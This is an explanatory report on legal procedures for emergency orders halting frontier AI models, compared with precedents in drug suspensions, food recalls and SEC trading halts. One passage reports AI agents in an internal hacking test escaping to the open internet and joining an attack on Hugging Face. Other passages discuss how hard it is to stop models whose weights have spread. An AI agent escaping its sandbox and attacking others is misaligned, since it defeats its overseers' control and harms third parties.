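# Emergency orders to halt frontier AI models: procedure and precedent from medicines, markets, aviation and the power grid

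## What an emergency order is

An emergency order is a binding government command that takes effect before the person it binds has had a full hearing. The AI company Anthropic received one at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone the same day. The company complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it disputed that a narrow way around one model's safeguards justified a recall.

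Governments issue emergency orders to pull food from shops, stop trading in a share, ground aircraft or keep a power plant running. They generally act before holding a hearing because a hearing would take weeks, and in that time people could die or lose their savings. The risk is that the official may be wrong, and a company may lose a great deal of business before anyone checks. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that agencies in almost every field of regulation, from aviation to export control, can issue such orders without a judge's prior approval, and that courts review them only afterwards.

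An emergency order typically runs through these steps:

1. Something triggers it, such as a cluster of poisonings, a second crash of the same aircraft type, or a demonstrated way round a model's safeguards.
2. An official with legal authority issues the order, usually with a short statement of reasons.
3. The order takes effect, often the moment the company receives it, and the company must obey or face penalties.
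4. The agency hears the company's side, days or weeks later.
5. A court reviews the order, if the company asks and the law allows it to ask yet.
6. The order ends. The agency withdraws it, a court sets it aside, a longer order replaces it, or it lapses on a fixed date.
7. Somebody bears the loss. Unless a statute provides otherwise, that is mostly the company, its staff and its customers.

Real cases skip steps or repeat them. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck, a company that serves offshore rigs, sued, and a federal district court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued a second one with the same effect. The district judge held the department in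 contempt and ordered it to pay more than $500,000 in fees, but a court of appeals reversed because it read the injunction as covering only the first ban. Perez, who recounts the case, adds that rigs left the Gulf and two drillers later went bankrupt. The spill itself presumably caused some of that damage. The way an order ends, and who pays for it, can therefore matter as much as whether it was lawful.

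### Orders, rules and finality

The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the text of the 1946 statute that governs how US federal agencies act, defines a rule as an agency statement of "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is the "final disposition" of any other matter, including licensing. To make a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments, which tends to take months at least. An order settles a particular matter, usually for named parties, and needs no public comment. For example, a ban on releasing any model above a certain size without a safety test would be a rule, while an instruction to one company to stop running a particular model tonight would be an order.

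The distinction between orders and rules is less clear in practice. An order that grounds every aircraft of one type binds dozens of airlines and works much like a rule. The drilling ban was similarly broad, and the judge objected to that breadth. Rules can also serve the same purpose as emergency orders. An automatic trigger, which halts activity at a preset threshold without an official's decision, has to come from a rule or something like one because it must be written before the emergency.

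A company that wants a court to review an order usually has to show that it is "final agency action". The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a final action must mark the end of the agency's decision-making, rather than a tentative step, and must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Sheffner (2018) explains in *D.C. Circuit Rules FTC Opinion Letter Not “Final Agency Action”*, a Congressional Research Service note, that courts require finality so that they do not interrupt officials who are still making up their minds. An action can be final without ordering anyone to act. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court allowed landowners to challenge the Corps' formal finding that federal water law covered their property.

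Many agencies begin an emergency action with a provisional order, a short-term order that rests on a preliminary judgment and lapses unless a final order replaces it. A provisional order to shut down a model plainly has legal consequences, but it is much less clear that the order ends the agency's decision-making, since the agency expects to hold a hearing and decide again.

The law is also unsettled on how much weight courts should give to the immediate damage. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered a letter in which Federal Trade Commission staff had concluded that one telemarketing technology fell under the rules on robocalls. Two judges held that a staff opinion was too tentative to review. Judge Millett dissented, partly because the industry expected immediate layoffs and cutbacks. Sheffner notes that some courts have gone further, treating an agency's failure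 to act on a petition about DDT pesticides as final because so much depended on it. A company under a provisional order therefore has an argument for early review, though not a safe one. Congress can rule out that argument by statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the first bill with a full procedure for halting AI models, would do so by declaring that a provisional order is not final.

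By default, the company does not have to go back to the agency before it goes to court. Under the statute's text on govinfo, an action that is otherwise final stays final whether or not anyone has asked for reconsideration, and an agency can require an internal appeal first only if it suspends the action in the meantime. An agency therefore needs a specific statute to keep its order in force while requiring the company to ask for a rehearing before it sues, and some agencies have one.

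### The test for a stay

Court review can easily outlast the emergency. During the review, the company can ask for a stay, which suspends the order's legal force until the court decides. A stay differs from an injunction, in which a court orders a person to do or not do something.

The usual test comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), whose full text is on FindLaw. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted the government to hold off deporting him while a court considered his case. The government argued that he had to meet a stricter standard, which Congress had written for injunctions. By seven votes to two the Supreme Court disagreed and applied the traditional four questions:

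- Has the applicant made a strong showing that it is likely to win?
- Will it suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
- Would a stay substantially injure the other parties with an interest in the case?
- Where does the public interest lie?

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the most important factors for granting a stay are the applicant's likelihood of success and the irreparable harm the applicant would suffer without one. He added that a mere possibility of either is not enough. When the government is the opposing party, harm to others and the public interest count as a single factor. Even an applicant who faces irreparable harm has no right to a stay.

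The merging matters a good deal for a safety order, because the government's case on both points is the danger itself. A judge with a few days to decide must weigh the company's losses, which accountants can estimate, against a hazard that the agency may understand only in outline. Probably few judges would risk suspending the order unless the agency's evidence looked very weak.

Congress can take the decision away from the judge by making a stay automatic when the challenger files. US immigration law worked that way until 1996. A deportee's case ended once they left the country, so filing a petition stopped most deportations. Congress then let cases continue from abroad and repealed the automatic stay. On that logic, an automatic stay makes most sense where carrying out the order would end the challenge. Halting an AI service mostly wouldn't do that, since the company keeps the model and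 can switch it back on if it wins, though it may never recover the revenue and customers it lost in the meantime.

### What there is to halt in an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models; the FRONTIER Act would set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model halt is an order that stops a frontier model's development, its release or the developer's own use of it. Because anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, the effect of a halt depends greatly on who holds the weights.

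The government can halt a training run. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A run on that scale is hard to hide and easy to stop. But developers save the model's weights many times during training and keep copies on many machines, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.

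In July 2013 an oil train that its engineer had parked for the night rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Transport Canada responded with orders on how to secure a train after stopping it. An order to halt a training run would similarly have to specify who guards the half-trained model.

A hosted service is the easiest thing to stop because customers send their requests to computers that the developer owns or rents, and never hold the weights. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of how far countries can rely on foreign AI, points out that an administrative order can remove such a model at any time and without notice. But an order aimed at some users can end up stopping the service for all of them, as happened with Fable 5.

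Internal use means that the developer runs the model for its own research, coding or testing, whether or not the public has access. A halt that covered only public release would still allow internal use, which can also lead to serious harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of the hacking abilities of some 1,200 agents (AI systems that act through software tools). According to Perez, they broke out to the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An order against internal use is also the hardest to police. A finished model can run on a few GPUs, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the developer's own machines.

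An emergency order effectively cannot reach published weights. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns that a developer whose weights are released or leaked can no longer shut down the systems that others build with them. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If only a small group has the weights, the authorities might still step in, but they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. The *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down an AI system in an emergency is fairly straightforward inside data centres but much harder once the system has spread to personal computers.

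An order about weights is therefore of little use once they are published, so a stay matters more than it would for a hosted service. If a judge stays an order against a hosted service and the government later wins, the company switches the service off again, and the public has faced some extra risk in the meantime. If a judge stays an order against publishing weights and the company publishes them that weekend, winning the case would no longer help the government.

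### Four procedural features and four older fields

No US law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation, Perez finds. Of the forty AI governance instruments that *The Law of Stop* surveys, from the United States, Europe and Asia, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains when operation may resume. Older fields have had decades to work out such details. Four of them largely decide how much an emergency order can achieve and how badly a mistaken one hurts:

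- Stay rules settle whether the order remains in force during a challenge, and whether the company has to persuade a judge or merely file.
- Review windows are the deadlines for bringing a challenge or deciding one. If an order lasts 30 days and a court needs 60, nobody may ever rule on it.
- Deemed denials treat an agency's silence past a deadline as a refusal, so that the challenger can go to court. The Administrative Procedure Act already counts a "failure to act" as agency action, but without a fixed deadline the company first has to argue about how long is too long.
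- Compensation rules determine who pays when the order was a mistake, or was right but ruined a company that had done nothing wrong. The US Constitution requires payment for a taking, meaning government action that amounts to seizing private property. Whether a halt can be one is a matter of dispute.

Regulators of food and medicines, stock markets, aircraft and the electricity grid have answered these questions differently, and each field has something in common with AI models. People may already have a contaminated food or harmful drug at home. Stock markets can fall faster than officials can meet, so they rely partly on automatic triggers. Aircraft of one type share a design, so a defect behind two crashes may be present in the whole fleet, much as a flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy. Hospitals, factories and nearly everyone else depend on the grid, where shutting down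 is often the danger, and the US government has used its emergency orders to make power plants keep running.

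## Food and medicines: recalls and suspensions, 1908 to 2018

The American rule that officials may seize first and hold a hearing afterwards comes largely from a dispute over 47 barrels of poultry. In October 1906 Chicago health inspectors went to a cold storage warehouse and demanded the barrels, which a wholesale dealer had left there. They considered the meat rotten and meant to destroy it, as a city ordinance required for spoiled food. The warehouse company refused, so the inspectors blocked all goods from entering or leaving and threatened to arrest anyone who tried to move them. The company sued, arguing that the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take property without due process of law, entitled it to notice and a hearing before anyone destroyed the poultry.

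In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued that the poultry was sound and would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing, and that inspectors who destroyed the barrels would also destroy the proof of their condition. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance over a single dissent. Justice Peckham, writing for the majority, answered the three-month argument by noting that somebody would have to hold the poultry until the hearing ended, which could take a long time, and that the city would have to trust the warehouse or pay for a guard who might fail. He left it largely to legislatures to decide when the danger justified acting without a prior hearing.

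The owner could still get a hearing afterward by suing the people who had destroyed the food. The inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, and the defendants could win only by convincing a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. Officials today are mostly immune from such suits, so who pays for wrongly condemned goods has become a separate question. The justices were much less comfortable with the blockade of the warehouse, which they called "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company's lawyer chose not to press that point, and the decision rests only on the destruction of the food.

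### Eleven seizures of a harmless product

In 1950 the Court extended the principle to a product that nobody considered dangerous. Nutrilite was a capsule of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins. Its salesmen carried a booklet, one version of which credited Nutrilite with curing or greatly helping dozens of complaints, including ulcers, deafness and lack of ambition. The distributor, Mytinger & Casselberry, repeatedly revised the booklet, but federal food and drug officials still found it misleading. Between September and December 1948 the government made eleven seizures and filed a separate lawsuit for each, asking a court to condemn the goods. The law normally allowed only one such suit at a time over the same alleged mislabelling, but it allowed more when the agency had probable cause to believe that a product was dangerous or that its label would materially mislead buyers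 to their harm.

The distributor persuaded a lower court to block the campaign, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc* (1950). Justice Douglas reasoned that the agency's finding of probable cause had no binding legal effect by itself, because the Attorney General still had to decide whether to sue and the owner would get a full hearing in that suit. He compared the finding to a grand jury's indictment, which can ruin a reputation long before trial. Where only property is at stake, he wrote, due process requires a hearing "at some stage". He also thought that if a district court could freeze the seizures while it heard the case, the public would lose the quick protection that Congress had provided. The distributor could, however, merge the eleven suits into one trial. Later cases have paid more attention to how long the owner has to wait for a hearing.

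Justice Jackson's dissent is the more troubling part of the case. After a long trial, the lower court had made 43 findings of fact, which amounted to a conclusion that officials had brought so many suits to harass the company and hurt its business before any judge could hear its defence. The majority did not dispute or overturn those findings. Justice Frankfurter agreed that Congress could give an agency this much discretion but thought that a court should still hear evidence of its abuse. Under *Ewing*, a company that suspects bad faith therefore has to wait for the ordinary hearing, by which time the seizures may already have damaged its business.

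### The power to suspend a medicine

Neither case involved a product that the government had approved. A medicine cannot go on sale in the United States without the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The ordinary way to withdraw an approval is slow because it requires notice and a hearing, and the medicine stays on the market in the meantime. In 1962 Congress added a faster way. Under the food and drug statute, *P.L. 75–717* (1938, as later amended; Social Security Administration copy), the Secretary of Health and Human Services may suspend an approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". The manufacturer then gets prompt notice and the chance of an expedited hearing. The Secretary or acting Secretary must make the decision personally and cannot delegate it to FDA.

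FDA's regulation at the time defined an imminent hazard as one that needed correcting at once to prevent injury and should not continue during a hearing. Officials could act before the injury happened. Senators had expected the Secretary to use the power only under the most extreme conditions, and no Secretary used it for fifteen years.

That changed with phenformin, a pill that let adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin put off taking it and keep to a less strict diet. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously to take it off the market. On 22 April 1977 the Health Research Group, part of the consumer organisation Public Citizen, petitioned the Secretary, Joseph Califano, to declare an imminent hazard. FDA began the ordinary withdrawal procedure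 on 6 May, held a public hearing on the petition a week later and sent Califano its analysis in June and July. He suspended the drug on 25 July.

Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order*, the trial judge's opinion in the lawsuit that followed, sets out the figures behind that decision. FDA's drug bureau estimated that 0.25 to 4 of every 1,000 users developed lactic acidosis each year, which implied 4 to 60 deaths a month. The ordinary procedure would take another six to twelve months, during which 10 to 700 people could die. These ranges are very wide, but even the bureau's low estimate put the death rate at five times that of other widely used drugs known to kill some patients. Its high estimate put the rate at eighty times.

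Califano weighed five things:

- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary procedure ran its course
- how likely the drug was to cause that harm in the meantime
- what risk patients would run if they lost the drug at once, given the other treatments available
- how likely the ordinary procedure was to end in withdrawal anyway
- whether there was some other way to protect the public

An official who asks whether the drug would probably lose its approval anyway is doing roughly what a judge does when weighing the likelihood of success before granting a stay. The question about patients explains the order's oddest feature, a 90-day delay before it took effect. General marketing could continue until 23 October so that most patients could switch treatment in an orderly way. Califano also arranged for limited distribution to the few patients for whom the benefit outweighed the risk. The bureau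 estimated that between 12 and 180 people would die during those three months if use continued as before. Use presumably fell quickly once doctors heard the news, so the real toll was probably lower.

### Forsham v. Califano

Seven diabetes specialists and six patients brought the challenge in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) on 29 August. They argued that "imminent" meant a crisis, and that a danger the government had known about for years and was allowing to continue for another 90 days could hardly be one. They also argued that the statute allowed only immediate suspension, so Califano had no authority to phase the drug out or keep supplying a few patients.

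Judge Corcoran refused to block the order. He applied arbitrary-and-capricious review, a deferential test of whether an agency's decision was reasoned and supported, not whether it was right. He took his reading of "imminent hazard" from pesticide cases, which required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm before the ordinary procedure could realistically finish. The age of the data did not matter much to him, because FDA maintained that it had understood the size of the risk only after reviewing the data again that summer. Disagreement among respectable scientists did not matter to him either. On the 90 days, he reasoned that because the statute says the Secretary "may" suspend immediately, the Secretary could also suspend less abruptly.

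The judge found the harm to patients who would lose the drug the hardest part of the case, but he thought the possible deaths outweighed it. He also refused the government's request to end the case in its favour, because the parties still disagreed about material facts. So the plaintiffs could in principle have gone on to show that FDA's estimates were wrong. But the judge filed his order on 21 October, two days before the deadline for phenformin to leave the market.

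The doctors and patients had less reason than the Chicago warehouse to say they were taken by surprise. Four of the thirteen had spoken at FDA's hearing in May, and three more had sent written comments. But the emergency procedure was slow. Califano took 94 days to act on the petition and then allowed another 90, about six months in all. The judge expected the ordinary procedure to produce final orders no earlier than late 1977. The suspension may therefore have come only weeks or months sooner than a final order, though the manufacturers could have appealed a final order.

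### Has anyone used the power since?

Phenformin is apparently the only drug the FDA has banned as an imminent hazard. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a Public Citizen newsletter, describes it that way, as does *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*, a history of the diabetes trial that tested the drug.

The Health Research Group tried again in 1984 with phenylbutazone and a related painkiller, which could destroy patients' ability to make blood cells. The group estimated 25.3 deaths per million users, but FDA got 16 after adjusting the underlying English data for the American population. According to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, Secretary Margaret Heckler then compared FDA's figure with the benchmarks from the phenformin decision. Penicillin caused about 20 fatal allergic reactions per million cases,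 and oral contraceptives caused 10 to 30 deaths from blood clots per million patient-years. She put phenformin at 60 to 1,000 deaths per million users (the rates in Corcoran's opinion are about twice as high). The phenformin decision, the only use of the power, had become the standard for suspending later drugs. Since the painkillers fell within the range the department had earlier found acceptable, Heckler refused to suspend them and asked for stronger label warnings.

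A similar suspension in 2025 relied on a different power. FDA licenses vaccines under separate rules for biologics, which are medicines made from living material. A regulation lets the FDA Commissioner suspend a biologics licence when there are reasonable grounds to believe the product is unsafe and a danger to health. The Commissioner has delegated this power to the director of FDA's biologics centre. On 22 August 2025 the director, Vinayak Prasad, used it to suspend the licence for Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. His letter to the manufacturer (FDA, 2025) cites 32 reports of serious illness after vaccination, including three deaths, and gives 1:35 that afternoon as the time the suspension took effect.

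Sixteen days earlier FDA had approved new safety wording for the same vaccine and lifted a recommended pause in its use by older people. Prasad wrote that his centre had received four more reports on 15 August. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) notes that he acted one day after the manufacturer, Valneva, gave no sign that it would stop distribution itself, and that the regulation does not directly provide for a hearing. In January 2026 Valneva was still waiting to hear more about its formal response when FDA said it would also halt trials of the vaccine (Valneva 2026). The company gave up its US licence. FDA had no deadline for deciding, so its first order in effect became final.

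### Recalls, mostly voluntary

Suspending an approval stops new sales, while a recall is meant to retrieve products already in shops, pharmacies and homes. Most American drug recalls are voluntary because Congress has never given FDA a general power to order them. FDA asks for a recall, and the company usually agrees, knowing that the agency can publicise the danger or go to court for a seizure or an injunction. Congress has made three main exceptions, and each starts with an order to stop distribution, before anyone has to take goods back.

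The exception for medical devices dates from 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* chapter, if FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can have an informal hearing within 10 days, after which FDA may extend the order to a recall. The recall cannot include devices held by individual patients, or devices in hospitals if removing them would be riskier than leaving them, which could easily be true of ventilators. These orders appear to be rare, but a firm count is hard to give because FDA does not have to report on them yearly.

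Congress gave FDA the power to order food recalls in 2011, and the process is faster. FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for the 2024 fiscal year describes the steps. FDA must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company does not, FDA can order it to stop distribution, and must offer an informal hearing within two days of that order. FDA can order the recall only after offering that hearing. If the evidence is inadequate, FDA must withdraw or change the order. Infant formula has its own recall rules.

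FDA used its power to order food recalls three times in the power's first eight years, according to Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021). In 2013 it sent notices to Kasel, which made pet treats contaminated with salmonella, and to the maker of a dietary supplement linked to liver damage, and both then recalled their products. FDA issued an order only in the third case, in April 2018, when it required Triangle Pharmanaturals to recall products made from kratom, a plant that people take as a stimulant or painkiller, because of salmonella. FDA did not use the power in the 2024 fiscal year.

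An October 2018 law on the opioid crisis created the third exception, for controlled substances. FDA must let the company consult with it before ordering distribution to stop, and the company can have a hearing within 10 days of the order. As with devices, FDA may not order a recall that would do more harm than leaving the drug in use. There is no sign that FDA has issued such an order.

### Stopping a trial, and what silence means

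A drug still in testing has no approval to suspend and little supply to recall, so FDA uses a separate order, the clinical hold. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, FDA can stop a trial at any time if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the people taking part. It must confirm the hold in writing and specify the information it relied on. The company can then ask FDA in writing to lift the hold, and FDA must answer with reasons within 30 days. Unlike the other orders described here, holds are a routine part of drug development. Of these orders, the hold is also the closest to an order against a model that a company is still testing.

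If FDA misses the 30-day deadline, the hold stays in place, and the company would have to sue to get an answer. By contrast, a company may start a trial 30 days after sending FDA its plan unless FDA objects.

Makers of brand-name drugs used to petition FDA to look again at a cheaper copy awaiting approval, and the petition could hold up the competitor even if it had no merit. In 2007 Congress barred FDA from delaying approval because of such a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. It also required FDA to decide the petition within 180 days, which it shortened to 150 in 2012. FDA cannot extend the period, even if the petitioner agrees. If FDA has not answered by then, the law treats it as having taken final action, and the petitioner can go to court. A court must dismiss a case filed earlier.

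This is the closest thing in drug law to a deemed denial, although it protects competitors at least as much as petitioners. It doesn't cover petitions to take a dangerous drug off the market. FDA's general rules call for a response to such petitions within 180 days, but the response can be tentative. Petitioners who want a faster answer may have to sue. In *FDA Endocrine and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting on Troglitazone*, Sidney Wolfe, director of the Health Research Group, recalled that a Public Citizen lawsuit against FDA came before the phenformin ban.

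### Threat or dead letter?

Defenders of these powers can argue that rare use is a good sign, because companies give in when they know that an order would follow. Sceptics reply that the conditions are so burdensome that officials avoid using the powers, and that companies know this. The number of times the powers have been used is, on its own, consistent with both views.

The Kasel case is the best evidence that the threat of an ordered recall works. FDA's letter gave the company two business days to say whether it would recall its pet treats, and Food Safety Magazine reports that it gave in. The magazine warned other companies not to be reassured by how seldom FDA had used the power. But food companies also recalled products voluntarily before FDA gained the power to order recalls in 2011, because they worried about retailers and injury lawyers, as they still do. The high rate of voluntary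 recalls is therefore weak evidence that the threat works, and cases in which a company refused are more informative.

In March 2026 Raw Farm, a large producer of unpasteurised dairy, refused FDA's recommendation to recall its raw cheddar, which the agency had concluded was the likely source of an E. coli outbreak. More than half of the illnesses were in children aged three or younger, according to a statement from Rosa DeLauro's office in which members of Congress demanded a mandatory recall. The company said its own tests had found no E. coli. It began recalling certain cheeses on 2 April, and FDA never used its power to order a recall. Congress wanted to know why, according to *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends* (Henderson, 2026).

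The FDA may have held back because the cheese that tested positive had never gone to shops, according to its *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026), and officials would have had to defend an order within two days. But the law requires only a reasonable probability, not a contaminated packet from a shop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* notes that a negative test does not prove a food safe. Or the reason may have been political. The farm's founder has claimed the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as a customer, and E&E News' *RFK Jr.-favored farm linked to E. coli outbreak resists voluntary recall* reports that some Democrats and food-safety advocates suspected favouritism. Either way, a company defied a recommendation for about two weeks without receiving an order, which must weaken the threat of an order for the next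 company.

The imminent-hazard power fits the sceptics' view better. A cabinet member must personally decide to use it, and Califano took three months to do so even with the unanimous support of an advisory committee. Manufacturers have withdrawn dangerous drugs without such an order. The maker of troglitazone, the diabetes drug that Wolfe was attacking, withdrew it from the US market in 2000 at FDA's request. The possibility of an order may have influenced the maker, but FDA had other ways to press a manufacturer.

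The Ixchiq case suggests that how burdensome the procedure is matters a good deal. A centre director, who did not need a cabinet member's signature, suspended the vaccine a week after new reports arrived. This is only one case, though, and FDA's leadership was unusually willing to act against a vaccine. Morgan Lewis expects manufacturers to challenge such suspensions in court, but also thinks that one this abrupt could give FDA formidable leverage in negotiations, since a company that has seen it happen has more reason to cooperate the next time FDA asks.

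## Stock markets: trading suspensions and circuit breakers, 1978 to 2020

In food and drug law an official decides on every halt, but stock markets also have automatic halts. In the United States the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, can suspend trading when it thinks investors need protection. The exchanges also stop all trading automatically if share prices fall by a set percentage in a day. Traders have generally accepted the automatic halts, while the SEC's orders have caused more trouble. The Supreme Court ended the SEC's practice of issuing suspension orders one after another because one series went on for so long, and the SEC chairman behind the best-known order later regretted it.

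### Section 12(k)

The SEC's emergency powers are in section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. There are three of them, each with its own limits:

- The SEC can suspend trading in one security for up to 10 business days if, in its opinion, the public interest and the protection of investors require it.
- It can stop all trading on an exchange, or across the market, for up to 90 calendar days. It must first notify the President, who can block the decision.
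- In an emergency, meaning a major disturbance of the markets, it can change or suspend almost any trading requirement. Such an order lasts up to 10 business days. The SEC can extend it to a maximum of 30 calendar days if it finds that the emergency still exists.

The statute lets the President cancel a market-wide closure or an emergency order, but not the suspension of a single security. The 30-day maximum for emergency orders is a compromise. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a bill described in a U.S. House of Representatives (2001) report would have let these orders run for 30 business days and sometimes for 90 calendar days.

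Section 12(k) also makes these orders very hard to stay. A court may suspend one only if a panel of judges, after a hearing, finds that the SEC's action is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Unlike an applicant under the ordinary *Nken* test, the challenger effectively has to win its case before it can get temporary relief, however large its losses. The FRONTIER Act would apply a similar standard to orders against AI models. Even a quick hearing could take up much of a ten-day order.

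A neighbouring provision goes further. When an exchange starts trading a share listed elsewhere, the SEC can suspend that trading without a hearing during the first 60 days. Under the statute, this suspension is not final agency action, and the FRONTIER Act would treat provisional orders the same way. But far less is at stake in a trading suspension of this kind, because investors can still trade the share on its home exchange.

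### SEC v. Sloan

Samuel Sloan owned 13 shares in Canadian Javelin and had also bought and short-sold larger amounts of the stock. On 29 November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in it for ten days, apparently because the company had put out misleading press releases. The SEC issued a new order each time the last one expired, until January 1975. On 29 April 1975 it began a second series of suspensions because Canadian police were investigating possible manipulation of the share price. That series ran to 37 orders and lasted until 2 May 1976.

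Sloan sued during the first series. The appeals court threw out most of his claims as frivolous but took seriously the argument that the SEC could not issue one order after another. It put off deciding that point, partly because the SEC had offered him a hearing. Sloan asked for the hearing immediately and did not get it, so in April 1976 he sued again. The last order expired nine days later. He won in the appeals court and then argued his own case before the Supreme Court.

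In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court first had to decide whether it could still hear the case, since trading had resumed and the SEC had no plans to suspend the share again. It held that a court can hear a challenge to an expired order if the order was too short to be reviewed in time and the same person can reasonably expect to face another one. Otherwise an agency could escape review by keeping its orders short. Sloan could reasonably expect another suspension because he still seemed to own the shares and the company had a long record of trouble with regulators.

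All nine justices then agreed that the SEC had exceeded its powers. Justice Rehnquist, writing for six of them, held that the SEC could suspend trading for only ten days over any one set of circumstances, however many orders it issued. On the SEC's reading, it could have suspended trading in a share indefinitely by deciding every ten days that the danger continued. Rehnquist called even one suspension without notice or a hearing an "awesome power", and thought Congress would have been much clearer if it had meant the SEC to extend a suspension almost without limit. The statute requires notice and a hearing for longer measures, such as suspending a share's registration for up to 12 months. He read the ten days as time for the SEC to prepare one of those measures or to ask a court for an injunction.

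The SEC had some reasonable arguments. It had issued consecutive orders since 1944, and a Senate committee had accepted the practice in 1963. Rehnquist replied that a few remarks in thousands of pages of legislative documents did not amount to approval by Congress, and that a Senate committee had said in 1975 that it expected the SEC to use the hearing procedure for long cases. The SEC also argued that investors needed time to learn about a manipulation. Rehnquist answered that the SEC could publish its reasons on the tenth day and let investors judge.

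The ruling covers only repeated orders based on the same circumstances. It leaves open whether the SEC can issue a second order straight after the first to deal with a new danger. Justice Brennan saw that this gap could make the ruling worthless, because the SEC gave almost no reasons for its suspensions. Its public notices repeated the same standard sentence, and Sloan had learned more only by requesting staff memoranda, which the SEC censored heavily. When the SEC eventually agreed to hear him, it required him to explain under oath why its undisclosed conclusions were wrong. Brennan noted that one suspension had lasted 13 years, and said he would be very reluctant to allow consecutive orders unless the SEC stated its reasons each time. Justice Blackmun was less sure that Congress had ruled out every repeat order. He thought that ten days might sometimes be too short to warn the public,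 and that suspending a company's registration was no help when someone outside the company was manipulating the price.

Even a suspension with a strict time limit can do lasting damage. In July 2026 Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar asked the SEC to suspend trading for ten business days whenever the government adds a Chinese company to certain national-security lists. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warns that a suspension this short can still be a practical death sentence for a stock. The risk is probably greatest for small companies that trade outside the exchanges, where brokers must review a company's disclosures before they can quote its shares again. In *Sloan* the SEC acknowledged that it seldom suspended shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so there is little experience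 of how a suspension would affect a company the size of Alibaba.

### The 2008 ban on short selling

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. In September 2008, as large banks were failing, the SEC believed that short sellers were driving the shares of financial companies below their real value. This could be dangerous because a bank whose share price collapses may be unable to borrow. On the evening of 18 September, the SEC used its power to issue emergency orders to ban short selling in financial shares. The ban covered 799 companies and was set to last until 2 October (SEC 2008).

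The SEC had clearly drafted its 2008 order banning short selling in a hurry. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) reports that the list of companies covered contained only 797 names and omitted some obvious financial firms. Three days later the SEC handed control of the list to the exchanges, which added dozens of companies, including General Motors and General Electric, both of which had large finance arms. Eight companies asked to come off it. The SEC did exempt market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at any time. The New York Stock Exchange had made the mistake of including them in its 1931 ban.

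On 2 October the SEC found that the emergency still existed and extended the ban until 17 October or three business days after the President signed the bank rescue law, whichever came first. He signed the law the next day, so the ban ended on 8 October after 14 trading days. The SEC had set the ban to end once a more lasting remedy was in place, much as Rehnquist had described the purpose of the ten-day suspensions.

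Boehmer and his co-authors compared 727 of the banned shares with 727 that traders could still sell short, from August to October 2008. They matched the shares by exchange, company size, trading volume and whether options existed on them. The ban certainly reduced short selling, which fell by about 77% in the larger companies. But except among the smallest quarter of companies, trading in the banned shares became considerably more expensive and their prices fluctuated more within the day. The ban doesn't seem to have raised share prices either. This is hard to judge for the companies on the original list, because news of the rescue law was also affecting bank shares. It is easier to judge for companies added later, whose shares did consistently worse than the comparison group while the ban lasted.

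The study is good evidence about trading conditions, although the ban mostly covered financial companies, and the crisis might have disrupted trading in their shares more than in other shares even without the ban. The study cannot show whether the ban saved any bank from failing, which was its main purpose. Financial shares lost a quarter of their value during those three weeks, according to Barr (2008), and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the ban.

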